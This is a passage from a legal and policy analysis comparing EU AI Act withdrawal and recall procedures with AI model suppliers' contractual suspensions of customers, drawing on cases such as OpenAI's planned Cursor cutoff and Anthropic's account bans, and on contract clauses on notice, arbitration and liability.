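Suppliers don't have to follow such a procedure, but they do need grounds in a contract. The most closely reported case began on 28 August 2026, when OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, an AI coding tool. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX.

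An expected breach would be a weak basis for suspension under OpenAI's standard agreement. But Cursor's custom contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of control, so OpenAI didn't have to prove that anyone had misused its models.

OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November, 76 days after the notice, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Existing models would keep working until the cutoff, but Cursor would immediately stop getting new ones, including Astra, the more capable model OpenAI was about to release.

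Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had an interest in reassuring customers, but the figure is plausible because Cursor offered models from several suppliers. Anthropic promptly promised more computing capacity for its models in Cursor.

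Developers could also have got around the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or by using the models through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. OpenAI's decision was aimed at its contract with Cursor's owner and left developers free to buy the same models themselves.

On 12 November, when the cutoff was due, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Grok Build also gained access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

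*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. OpenAI did not describe that progress, and neither company disclosed the financial terms. The new protections may have resolved OpenAI's concern about distillation. Clubic also relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just bought. Whichever explanation is right, the notice gave OpenAI leverage to negotiate a new contract. An authority is not supposed to use a recall that way, though it can also accept commitments instead of issuing an order.

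### Four earlier cutoffs

A year earlier, Anthropic had cut another coding tool, Windsurf, off from most of its Claude supply after the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced on 3 June 2025 that it had lost nearly all its direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

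After Anthropic cut off its access in June, Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere at short notice and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition bought the company, and Anthropic restored access. Windsurf's prospective owner had changed between June and July, but the tool had not changed in any way relevant to safety.

Anthropic confirmed on 1 August 2025 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the companies seem to have disagreed about which uses counted as evaluation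 and which as product development. Neither company published the usage records that could have settled the question.

In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The company cited its ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

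Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article appeared. If so, the programme probably continued without Microsoft after the cutoff.

OpenAI cut off access to its models for FoloToy, a Chinese maker of AI toys, over a danger to children. On 13 November 2025, the consumer organisation U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model. The bear had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

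FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety review. In the AI Act's terms, it had withdrawn its product. OpenAI's suspension could also disable bears that children already owned, because those bears depended on a hosted model. Later that month the bear was back on sale, and FoloToy's website listed newer OpenAI models, which suggests that OpenAI had restored its access.

| Customer and supplier | Stated ground | Notice | Outcome |
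|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, Anthropic (June 2025) | Likely sale to a competitor; limited computing power | Less than five days | Access restored after a different company bought Windsurf |
| OpenAI, Anthropic (August 2025) | Use of Claude contrary to its terms, before a competing launch | None made public | General access ended; Anthropic promised access for evaluations |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft (September 2025) | Mass surveillance of civilians | None made public, but a public review lasted about six weeks | Some services disabled; other contracts continued |
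| FoloToy, OpenAI (November 2025) | Violation of usage policies, after unsafe answers to testers | None made public | Toy back on sale within weeks, apparently with OpenAI models |
| Cursor, OpenAI (August 2026) | Change of owner; expected violation of terms | 76 days | Cutoff postponed, then cancelled under a new agreement |

### What moved the suppliers

Ownership prompted the Windsurf and Cursor cases, but competition was also closely involved in both because the actual or expected owner developed rival models. Anthropic's action against OpenAI concerned competition more directly. FoloToy is the only clear safety case among the five. Microsoft acted to protect people's privacy, which in the AI Act's terms would be closer to fundamental rights than to safety. None of the suppliers said that a law or an authority had required it to act.

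This sorting relies heavily on the suppliers' stated reasons, and a company can have several motives at once. OpenAI had a documented reason to distrust SpaceX, but it was also in a long feud with Musk, whose lawsuit against it had failed only in May. Anthropic may have been short of computing power when it cut Windsurf's capacity, but it still had to choose which customer would get less.

These five cases can't show how often suppliers cut customers off or which motive is most common. They became news because the customer was famous or the facts were shocking. If a supplier suspended the small company behind the hiring tool, forty employers would notice, but the suspension probably wouldn't make the news. The sample also can't show how much warning an ordinary customer gets, or whether customers usually regain access as Windsurf did. It leaves out every case in which a supplier knew of a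 serious problem and kept the account open.

Suppliers had their contractual powers throughout the period, but the Commission had held its powers over models for only four months, and national authorities could not yet enforce the high-risk rules. The tally of five cutoffs and no public AI Act orders is therefore a poor measure of which route works better.

In both the Microsoft and the FoloToy cases, outsiders published the evidence before the supplier acted. Cases that a supplier finds through its own monitoring would be largely missing from the public record, because the supplier has little reason to announce them and the customer has even less. These two cases are therefore only weak evidence that suppliers rarely find serious misuse themselves.

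## What notice, hearing and appeal does each route give?

Before ordering a company to withdraw an AI system, an authority must normally give its reasons and allow the company at least ten working days to reply. A model supplier can suspend a customer's access first and deal with objections afterwards. Either can get the facts wrong, and the order of these steps determines whether a system such as a hiring tool stays online during the dispute.

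### Before a national order

Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order. Article 18 doesn't require a meeting, so an exchange of letters would probably be enough. Every order must state its exact grounds. The authority must send it without delay and explain how the company can challenge it under national law, and by when.

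A statement that the hiring tool "discriminates" would hardly be an exact ground on its own. The authority would need to name the rule, such as the requirement to check training data for bias, and describe its evidence so that the provider could contest the finding or fix the fault. Governments acting under other laws can be much vaguer. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, in a directive that cited unspecified "national security authorities", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026).

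The hearing period is added to the time for compliance under Article 79, which can be up to 15 working days. With the full 15 days, the total is 25 working days, or five weeks. The table applies this to the order of 1 March 2028 from the earlier example, assuming no public holidays. The urgent column also assumes that the authority gives the tool provider two working days to comply.

| Step | Ordinary order | Urgent order |
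|---|---|---|
| Authority announces the planned order | 15 February | No announcement |
| Hearing period ends | 29 February | Hearing follows the order |
| Authority issues the order | 1 March | 15 February |
| Deadline for compliance | 22 March | 17 February |
| Earliest recall by the authority itself | 23 March | 18 February |

The ordinary route could take even longer. Article 18 applies to any measure, so the tool provider could demand another hearing before the authority itself recalls the tool from the national market. That would postpone the recall to about 7 April. An authority can probably avoid this delay by saying in its first letter that it will recall the tool if the provider does nothing, and by hearing the provider on both steps together.

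The authority may skip the prior hearing only if urgency makes it impossible. The urgency must be based on health, safety or another public interest that the legislation protects. Under the AI Act, those interests include fundamental rights, so an authority could at least argue for an urgent order against the hiring tool. If it skips the hearing, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order.

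Even in urgent cases, the system must first be evaluated, which may take months. National law determines whether a court challenge suspends the order.

### Providers of general-purpose models

Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, with the necessary adjustments, to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure under Article 93. Without Article 94, the Act would therefore expressly guarantee the provider a hearing only before a fine, by which time it might already have withdrawn its model.

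Article 18 seems to cover a Commission request for withdrawal, even though its text refers to measures, decisions and orders rather than requests. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine, and Article 94 would have little effect if it didn't cover such requests. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also supports this reading, because it requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm them.

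The model supplier should normally have ten working days to respond before the Commission requests a withdrawal. Article 93 sets no maximum period for complying with the request, so the Commission could allow more than 15 working days, or far fewer.

### Proceedings before the AI Office

Article 75d(1) also applies Article 18 to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds several safeguards that Article 18 does not give a company facing a national authority.

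The Office must notify the company when it opens a formal investigation. Article 75c(2) sets no period for replying to the preliminary findings that precede a decision on a breach. The minimum is presumably the ten working days in Article 18, though a company with thousands of pages to read could reasonably ask for more.

Under Article 75d(2), the company can also see the Office's file through "negotiated disclosure", in which the two sides agree who may read which documents and on what conditions. If they can't agree, the Office sets the conditions. The company has no right to see confidential information, the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities, although the Office may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove a breach. For example, if the Irish authority had asked the Office to investigate a hiring tool, the tool's provider might never see the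 request.

Article 75d(4) requires the Office to publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, with the names of the parties and any penalties. Article 18 has no such rule for national authorities. An employer could read about a decision by the Office on the Office's website, but might learn of a national order only from the tool provider. Article 75d(4) doesn't mention corrective orders that the Office might issue outside Article 75c under its general market surveillance powers.

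The company can challenge the Office's decisions before the EU courts, normally within two months. For fines and daily penalties, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction and may cancel, reduce or increase the amount. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision. The company has to ask the court for a suspension and show that it can't wait for the judgment, which may take years.

National judges have a smaller role. If national law requires a judge to authorise an on-site inspection, Article 75a(4) lets the judge check whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive. The judge may ask the Office why it suspects a breach, but may not demand material from the file or question whether the inspection is necessary.

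The detailed rules for these proceedings were still in draft in November 2026. Article 75d(3) allows the Commission to adopt rules on access to the file, and Article 75c(8) requires the same implementing act to specify the limitation periods, including what interrupts them. The Office has five years to act on a breach, starting when the breach occurs or, if it is continuing, when it ends. It then has five years to enforce a final decision.

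In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly supported the draft's rules on file access and limitation periods, but said it should do more to protect third parties who give the Commission information and should treat those involved equally on time limits. An engineer who reports that her employer hid test results has good reason to worry about who will read the file. But the accused company needs to know enough about her report to answer it, so the draft can't keep everything from such sources secret. The institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI, and the companies the AI Office supervises may well have different complaints.

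### Notice and cure under a supplier's contract

Under section 8.2 of its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to notify a business customer before suspending access, but it may act without warning to the extent reasonably necessary. The clause doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a message saying only that the customer "violated our policies" might be enough.

OpenAI's 2023 business terms also required it to make reasonable efforts to let customers resolve the issue before a suspension or termination. The 2025 agreement does not require this before a suspension. The thirty-day cure period before termination helps preserve the contract, but OpenAI can suspend access in the meantime.

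Section 8.1 provides a milder procedure for misuse by one person. OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an individual end user's account, and may suspend it itself only if the customer doesn't do so promptly. That suits a company whose staff use ChatGPT through a business workspace. It probably doesn't help the hiring tool's provider, because the forty employers have accounts with the tool and not "under" the provider's OpenAI account. The provider could block a misbehaving employer and tell OpenAI, but section 8.2 doesn't require OpenAI to give it that chance.

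Termination also makes any unpaid minimum spending due immediately under section 11.3, unless the customer ended the contract for cause. Suppose the tool provider had committed to spend $100,000 and had paid $40,000 when OpenAI terminated the contract. It would owe the other $60,000 for a service it could no longer use. As worded, the section applies even if OpenAI terminates over a copyright claim that is not the customer's fault. An arbitrator might decline to apply it in that situation, because OpenAI would have to refund prepaid amounts for unused services.

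OpenAI must also delete the customer's content within thirty days of termination, with exceptions for legal duties, written agreements and abusive content. A customer that needs its records for a dispute should therefore copy them early. AI Act authorities could want the same records, which gives the tool provider another reason to keep its own copy.

### Appeals and mistakes

The business agreement contains no separate appeal against a suspension, so a customer that denies there was a problem has to use the dispute procedure. By contrast, OpenAI's European consumer terms let individuals appeal through customer support if they think the company acted in error. Those terms also normally require OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to warn users before terminating their accounts, in time for them to export their data.

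Anthropic has an online form for appeals, which the user must reach by logging in to Claude.ai with the banned account. Anthropic says on its help page that it will reply "as soon as we can", but gives no deadline. Users of its Free, Pro and Max plans who are banned for policy violations can still log in to export their data.

In April 2026, for example, Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine financial technology firm Belo, complained on X that Anthropic had shut off more than 60 of the company's Claude accounts without warning. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the email he received. Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected many signals of policy violations and that its staff had reviewed them. It didn't identify the rule Belo had allegedly broken, and it directed the company to a Google form. Anthropic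 later restored access, and Molina said the ban had apparently been a false positive.

The account comes from the customer, and Anthropic may have had reasons it didn't publish, but the email would still fall well short of what Article 18 requires. Belo could hardly explain why the signals were misleading without knowing which rule it had supposedly broken. Molina's post went viral and he credited Twitter for the outcome, so a smaller customer with no audience might wait longer.

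From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The numbers were far lower a year earlier, as the table shows. The 2025 counts come from Anthropic (2025), and the percentages are calculated from the rounded figures.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
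| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

More than one appeal in ten succeeded in 2026, compared with about one in 35 the year before. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned a different mix of users. The 2025 description of the figures mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 description also covered the consumer and commercial terms and the rules on supported regions. So part of the sixteenfold rise in bans may come from broader counting.

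The low share of reversals among all bans doesn't prove that the other bans were correct. Many of those accounts probably belonged to spammers who had no reason to appeal, but some users may have opened a new account or switched to a competitor instead of appealing. The figures also combine individuals with companies and don't show how long an appeal takes, and a successful appeal after six weeks could come too late for the hiring tool's provider.

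### Arbitration and damages

If informal contacts fail, the dispute goes to arbitration under section 15 of OpenAI's business agreement, so a private decision-maker chosen under the contract decides it instead of a court. The customer first has to submit a form and try to settle. Either party may start arbitration if they haven't resolved the dispute within sixty days. If OpenAI suspended a customer's access on 1 March 2028 and the customer sent the form that day, arbitration couldn't start until the end of April, more than a month after the deadline in an ordinary national order.

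A single arbitrator from National Arbitration and Mediation, an American company, then decides the case. The parties can present it in writing, by telephone, by video, or in person in San Francisco or another place they agree on. The party that starts the arbitration pays all the filing fees. Customers can't bring a class action, but the agreement provides for arbitrating claims in batches when at least 25 customers bring similar ones through the same lawyers.

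For a customer in the European Union, Irish law governs the agreement and section 16.3 makes the courts of Dublin the exclusive venue, but section 15 requires arbitration and leaves certain preliminary questions to a Californian court. The most likely reading is that the Dublin courts hear only the claims that don't have to go to arbitration.

Those exceptions favour the supplier. Either party may ask a court to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the services, which is the order OpenAI would want against a customer. No exception covers a customer that wants its access back. The customer might still ask the Irish High Court for temporary relief, because Irish arbitration law allows courts to grant interim measures in support of an arbitration. It would need a strong case to persuade the court to make OpenAI keep serving a customer accused of misuse.

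Winning might also bring little money. Section 14.1 excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and section 14.2 limits total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the hiring tool earns $20,000 a week, its provider paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past year, and OpenAI wrongly suspends the tool for six weeks. The provider loses $120,000 in revenue. It can't recover the lost profit, and it can recover at most $60,000 for any direct loss it proves.

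Neither limit protects a party that acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so OpenAI could owe more for a suspension it knew to be groundless. An honest mistake based on an automated alert probably wouldn't count as either. The exclusion of lost profits is also uneven, because it doesn't protect a customer that breaks the restrictions in section 3.3, such as the ban on violating OpenAI's policies. According to ConductAtlas, the version in force since January 2026 still contains the arbitration clause, the twelve-month limit and the exclusion of lost profits.

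A company harmed by an authority's unlawful order doesn't face a contractual cap on damages, but EU law generally allows damages against a public authority only for a sufficiently serious breach. The company may therefore get no compensation if the authority made a reasonable mistake about a difficult technical question.

### European rules that limit a cutoff

EU law already restricts how companies may suspend or terminate some contracts. These rules protect different groups, but they largely don't cover a business that rents a model through an API.

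| Rule | Whom it protects | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC) | Consumers | Fair terms, normally including reasonable notice before a supplier ends an open-ended contract |
| Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), Article 13 | Businesses that had to accept another business's terms | Fair terms on access to and use of data, and on liability and remedies for data-related obligations |
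| Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150) | Businesses that reach consumers through an online intermediary | Reasons for a suspension, and normally thirty days' notice of termination |
| Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) | Users of hosting services and online platforms | Reasons for a suspension, and an internal complaint system on all but small platforms |

The directive on unfair terms protects someone who uses ChatGPT privately, but not the hiring tool's provider, which buys access for its business and would be excluded even if it were a one-person company. That protection for private users probably explains why OpenAI's European consumer terms let users go to their local courts and contain no arbitration clause. But under an addendum to the same terms, Californian law and the courts of San Francisco apply to anyone who uses the service for business, so a manager who ranks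 CVs on a personal account may have to sue in California.

Article 13 of the Data Act looks more promising, because it protects businesses. It presumes a term to be unfair if the term lets the stronger party terminate at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. Whether the notice is unreasonably short depends partly on how easily the other party could switch to a comparable service. A customer can rely on Article 13 only if it tried and failed to negotiate the term, so the tool provider should ask for a longer notice period even if it expects OpenAI to refuse.

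Article 13 of the Data Act concerns data, but a suspended tool provider mainly loses the use of a model. A court would have to stretch the article to treat that as a loss of access to data. The article would fit better if the suspension prevented the provider from retrieving files it had stored with the supplier. The Act's separate rules on switching between cloud services don't solve this problem, because they help customers leave a supplier rather than keep their access.

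The Platform-to-Business Regulation comes closest to the protection an API customer would want, but it applies only to services that help businesses offer goods or services to consumers. It doesn't protect the hiring tool's provider, because the model supplier doesn't introduce the provider to its customers, and those customers are employers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, in a proposal separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Repeal wouldn't change the provider's position.

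The regulation could matter more for apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's service terms describe apps that send a user's request to another company, such as a restaurant taking a reservation, and allow OpenAI to remove them. If OpenAI acts as an intermediary between restaurants and diners, a restaurant-booking company whose app it removes could claim a statement of reasons under the regulation. A recruiter who shares a GPT only with corporate clients could not claim one.

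The Digital Services Act protects business users as well as consumers, but its duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information that their users provide. A supplier whose model summarises a CV isn't hosting it, at least if the supplier doesn't keep the text. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law, and doesn't mention the API. This is the company's view of its own duties and doesn't bind the courts. An API customer could try to argue that a file-storage feature is hosting, but this would help mainly if the supplier suspended the account because of what the files contained.

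None of these rules clearly gives the tool provider a right to reasons or notice when it loses access to its model. The provider has to rely on its contract and on Irish contract law, so negotiating before signing is far more useful than appealing afterwards.

### Are hearings too slow?

A hearing is hardest to justify for a hosted system, because every day of delay adds users. If forty employers each use a faulty hiring tool to rank 20 applicants a day, it will rank another 8,000 people during a delay of ten working days. A model that gives workable instructions for sabotage could do much worse damage in that time, and its provider could cut off access within minutes.

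Article 18 lets an authority act first and hear the company later, which answers much of this objection. The hearing is also a small part of the delay. If an authority spends four months evaluating a system, skipping the hearing saves only two weeks. A power to impose a temporary limit during the investigation, like the one Italy used against DeepSeek, would save much more time.

The urgency exception applies only when urgency makes a prior hearing impossible. An authority that had left complaints about the hiring tool unanswered since the autumn would struggle to argue in February that it couldn't wait ten more days. It would have a much better argument if new tests had just revealed the fault.

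Hearings also prevent mistakes. If Anthropic had told Belo which signals worried it and allowed one day for a reply, more than 60 people might have kept their accounts. A wrong order does even more harm when it applies across the Union and not just to one customer. For most suspected faults in a hiring tool, two weeks seems a reasonable wait, especially if the provider switches off the disputed feature in the meantime.

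The objection is stronger for the AI Office. Article 75c requires the Office to send preliminary findings, with no exception for urgent cases, and Article 75d preserves specific rights like this one when it applies Article 18. If a company's system caused serious harm and the company refused to act, the Office would have to either follow the slower procedure or rely on its general market surveillance powers, whose use in such a case is uncertain. An express power to act first and hear the company promptly afterwards would remove that doubt.

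### Employers and applicants

The company that receives the order or the suspension gets the procedural rights, even though others may lose as much. If an authority orders an employer to stop using the hiring tool, the employer has its own rights under Article 18, because the AI Act extends that regulation to deployers. If the order goes to the tool provider, the authority doesn't have to consult the forty employers. They also can't easily challenge a decision of the AI Office, because the EU courts generally require an outsider to show that the decision affects it individually, not just as one customer among many.

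A rejected applicant may complain to the authority under Article 85, but she doesn't become a party to the case. She has no right under Article 18 to comment on a planned order and no access to the AI Office's file, even if her complaint started the investigation. If the authority decides that a software patch is enough, the tool provider will have had a chance to argue for that result, but she may not have.

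Both groups have less recourse under the contract. The employers can complain to the tool provider under their own subscriptions, but they have no agreement with the model supplier that would let them contest its decision. If that supplier were Anthropic, they couldn't open its appeal form, because that requires logging in to a banned account and they wouldn't have one.

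## How far does each reach down the supply chain?

A recall of the hiring tool should reach every employer in the European Union that uses it, but nobody has to tell the applicants. A cutoff by the model supplier applies to one account, and can disable products that have nothing wrong with them. In practice, how far either reaches depends largely on whose computers run the software.

### From the provider to the applicant

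Under Article 20(1) of the EU AI Act, which applies to hiring tools from December 2027, a provider that takes corrective action must inform its distributors and, "where applicable", the deployers, the authorised representative and importers. "Where applicable" probably covers cases where one of these parties doesn't exist. A provider might also use the phrase as an excuse not to contact employers that bought through a reseller and whose names it doesn't know. That excuse is weak for a hosted tool, because every employer logs in to the provider's own system and would see a notice there.

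Suppose the tool provider tells the forty employers that it is recalling the tool because the tool marks down people with career breaks. No article of the EU AI Act expressly obliges a deployer to obey a provider's recall. But the notice gives each employer reason to consider that ordinary use may endanger applicants' rights, so Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend use. The notice could also count as part of the instructions for use, which deployers must follow, because Article 3(15) defines these as the provider's information on matters such as the system's proper use. If the fault endangers nobody, only the argument based on the instructions for use is available.

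The employers' obedience matters mainly if they run the tool on their own servers, where the provider can't close their logins.

Article 20(1) doesn't mention the applicants. Under Article 26(11), an employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and Article 86 lets an applicant ask for an explanation if such a decision significantly harms them. Neither article requires anyone to tell applicants later that the system was faulty. A recall also doesn't reopen past decisions. If employers rejected 300 people because of the fault, they stay rejected unless an employer reconsiders or they bring a claim, which is difficult if they never hear of the recall.

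### Which systems an order covers

When an authority orders an operator to correct a system, Article 79(4) requires the operator to take appropriate action on "all the AI systems concerned that it has made available on the Union market". The reach of the order therefore depends on which company receives it:

- If the order goes to the tool provider, it covers all forty employers, in whichever EU countries they are.
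- If it goes to a reseller that supplied twelve of them, it covers those twelve.
- If it goes to one employer, Article 79(4) adds nothing, because that employer hasn't supplied the tool to anyone. The other thirty-nine can continue until the authority turns to the provider, unless they have their own duty to stop.

The Act doesn't define "concerned". If the tool provider sells the same ranking engine under a second brand, that product presumably has the same fault and needs correcting too. A version without the career-gap score might need no action. A competitor's hiring tool falls outside Article 79(4), even if it inherited the same bias from the same language model, because the tool provider didn't supply it. The authority would have to evaluate that tool separately. If the model is the problem, the Commission's powers under Article 93 would fit better.

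Under Article 79(3), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority that thinks the breach extends beyond its own country must also tell the Commission and the other member states, without undue delay, what it found and what it ordered. It must do this whether or not the operator obeys. The Polish authority should therefore hear of an Irish order early enough to check whether Polish employers receive the correction.

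### Foreign customers and in-house tools

Article 79(4) applies only to the Union market. The AI Act does not prevent the tool provider from continuing to sell the faulty tool to employers in Ohio. If the software is hosted, the provider can simply block European accounts and change nothing else.

A harder case is an employer in Ohio that uses its American subscription to rank applicants for its Dublin office. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used in the Union. But the provider arguably never made that subscription available on the Union market, so Article 79(4) may not cover it. The Irish authority could address the employer directly, and would probably find the Dublin office easier to deal with than the headquarters.

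A company that builds a hiring tool only for its own recruitment "puts it into service" under Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act, so Article 20 applies to it. But because the company hasn't supplied the tool to anyone, it has nothing to withdraw or recall, and there are no supplied systems to which Article 79(4) could extend corrective action. An authority can still order the company to bring the tool into compliance.

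If the company ignores that order, the authority can use Article 79(5) to prohibit or restrict putting the system into service. A court would probably reject an objection that putting into service means supply for *first* use and that the company's tool has already been running for a year. Accepting it would put tools that companies build for themselves beyond the reach of a ban as soon as they start using them. The authority could also rely on its general power to have a product made inoperable.

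The AI Act gives no right to a refund. An employer that paid for a year's subscription in January and loses the tool in March has to rely on its contract and on national contract law, which may well entitle it to some money back.

### Everything on the account

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* binds only OpenAI and its customer, but a suspension stops every product that sends requests through the customer's account. Suppose the hiring tool's provider also sells a staff rota planner that runs through the same account. If OpenAI suspends the account over the hiring tool, the shops and restaurants that use the rota planner lose it too. An authority's order against the hiring tool would not affect the rota planner, because the planner is a different system.

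The tool provider can reduce this risk by putting the rota planner in a subsidiary. Under section 1.4, an affiliated company can buy separately by signing its own order form, and OpenAI gives it a separate workspace and organisational ID, which makes it easier to suspend one product without the other. But if both companies order under the same agreement, a termination under section 11.2 ends "all Order Forms", so the subsidiary would be safer with its own agreement.

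The financial losses also tend to fall on the tool provider. Section 6.1 makes fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, so the provider may have to compensate forty employers while recovering nothing from OpenAI. Section 13.2 also requires a customer to cover third-party claims "related to" its applications. If an employer sued OpenAI over the sudden loss of the hiring tool, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from the tool provider, even if it had suspended access by mistake. The twelve-month cap on liability doesn't apply to this duty. An arbitrator might well read the clause more narrowly, since it would otherwise make the tool provider pay for OpenAI's own error.

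### Asking the customer to act first

Under Section 8.1, OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend a misbehaving end user and intervenes only if the customer doesn't. This can leave the rest of the account open. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI could suspend any end user's access itself.

The section probably doesn't cover an employer that uses the hiring tool, but this is arguable. The agreement defines an "End User" as anyone who uses a customer's application, which includes the employer. But it defines an "End User Account" as an account under the customer's own OpenAI account, which the employer doesn't have. The heading of section 8.1 uses the defined term, while the sentence that creates the power refers to "the relevant End User account", with a lowercase "a". If that phrase is read loosely to mean any account an End User holds, OpenAI could ask the tool provider to block an employer that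 filters out pregnant applicants.

Even on that reading, OpenAI couldn't close the employer's login, because the login exists only on the tool provider's system. If the tool provider refused to act, OpenAI would have to tolerate the misuse, find a technical way to block it, or suspend the tool provider, which would also cut off the other thirty-nine employers.

OpenAI would also have to know which employer was responsible. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how developers can restrict a model after releasing it. It notes that people who use a model through someone else's application can be harder to identify than paying customers, and that identifying them may require identity checks and data-sharing. If the hiring tool sends all forty employers' requests through one API key without labelling them by employer, OpenAI might see the misuse but be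 unable to trace it to a particular employer.

O'Brien and colleagues list several measures short of a shutdown. A developer can limit the number of requests, filter the output, remove a feature, or forbid high-stakes uses. It can also keep a list of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. In the hiring tool, for example, a filter that blocked ranking people by pregnancy or family status would stop that misuse for all forty employers without taking the tool away.

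### Whose computers run the model

The table compares four ways of supplying a model. It applies "withdrawal" and "recall" to models by analogy, because the Act defines them only for AI systems. "Termination" means the model's developer ends its contract or licence with one customer.

| Arrangement | Who can physically disable it | Withdrawal | Recall | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, bought directly | The developer, or a cloud partner running it on the developer's behalf | Stops new customers | Closes existing access, possibly within minutes | Stops everything on that customer's account; other customers keep access |
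| Model resold through a cloud platform | The cloud company; the developer only if its deal with that company gives it the means | Stops new customers once the platform delists the model | Works once the platform switches the model off | Ends a direct account but may leave access through the platform open |
| Software installed at the customer | The customer, unless the software needs the supplier's servers to work | Stops new installations | Relies on the customer to disable or delete it | Ends the right to use it; a self-contained copy can keep running |
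| Downloaded open weights | Whoever holds each copy | Removes the official download | Relies on each holder, or on orders against them | Ends one holder's licence, if the licence allows it; the files remain |

On a cloud platform, the customer usually has a contract with the cloud company, which also runs the model. That is why developers could have continued to use OpenAI's models in Cursor through Microsoft Azure. OpenAI's agreement also provides for resellers that take the order and the payment, but their customers still use OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI can still suspend it.

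O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care where partners, such as cloud companies, hold the model's parameters, and to agree response plans with them in advance. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault at a weekend needs to know whom to call at the cloud company and whether that person has to comply with its request.

OpenAI's service terms require customers to delete all copies of installed software once the licence ends. Components under an open-source licence are an exception, because any additional rights in that licence take precedence. OpenAI licenses the software only for use with its services, so most of it would be useless after a cutoff even if the customer kept it. A complete model on a hospital's own servers, by contrast, could run for years without contacting its supplier.

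### Models that anyone can download

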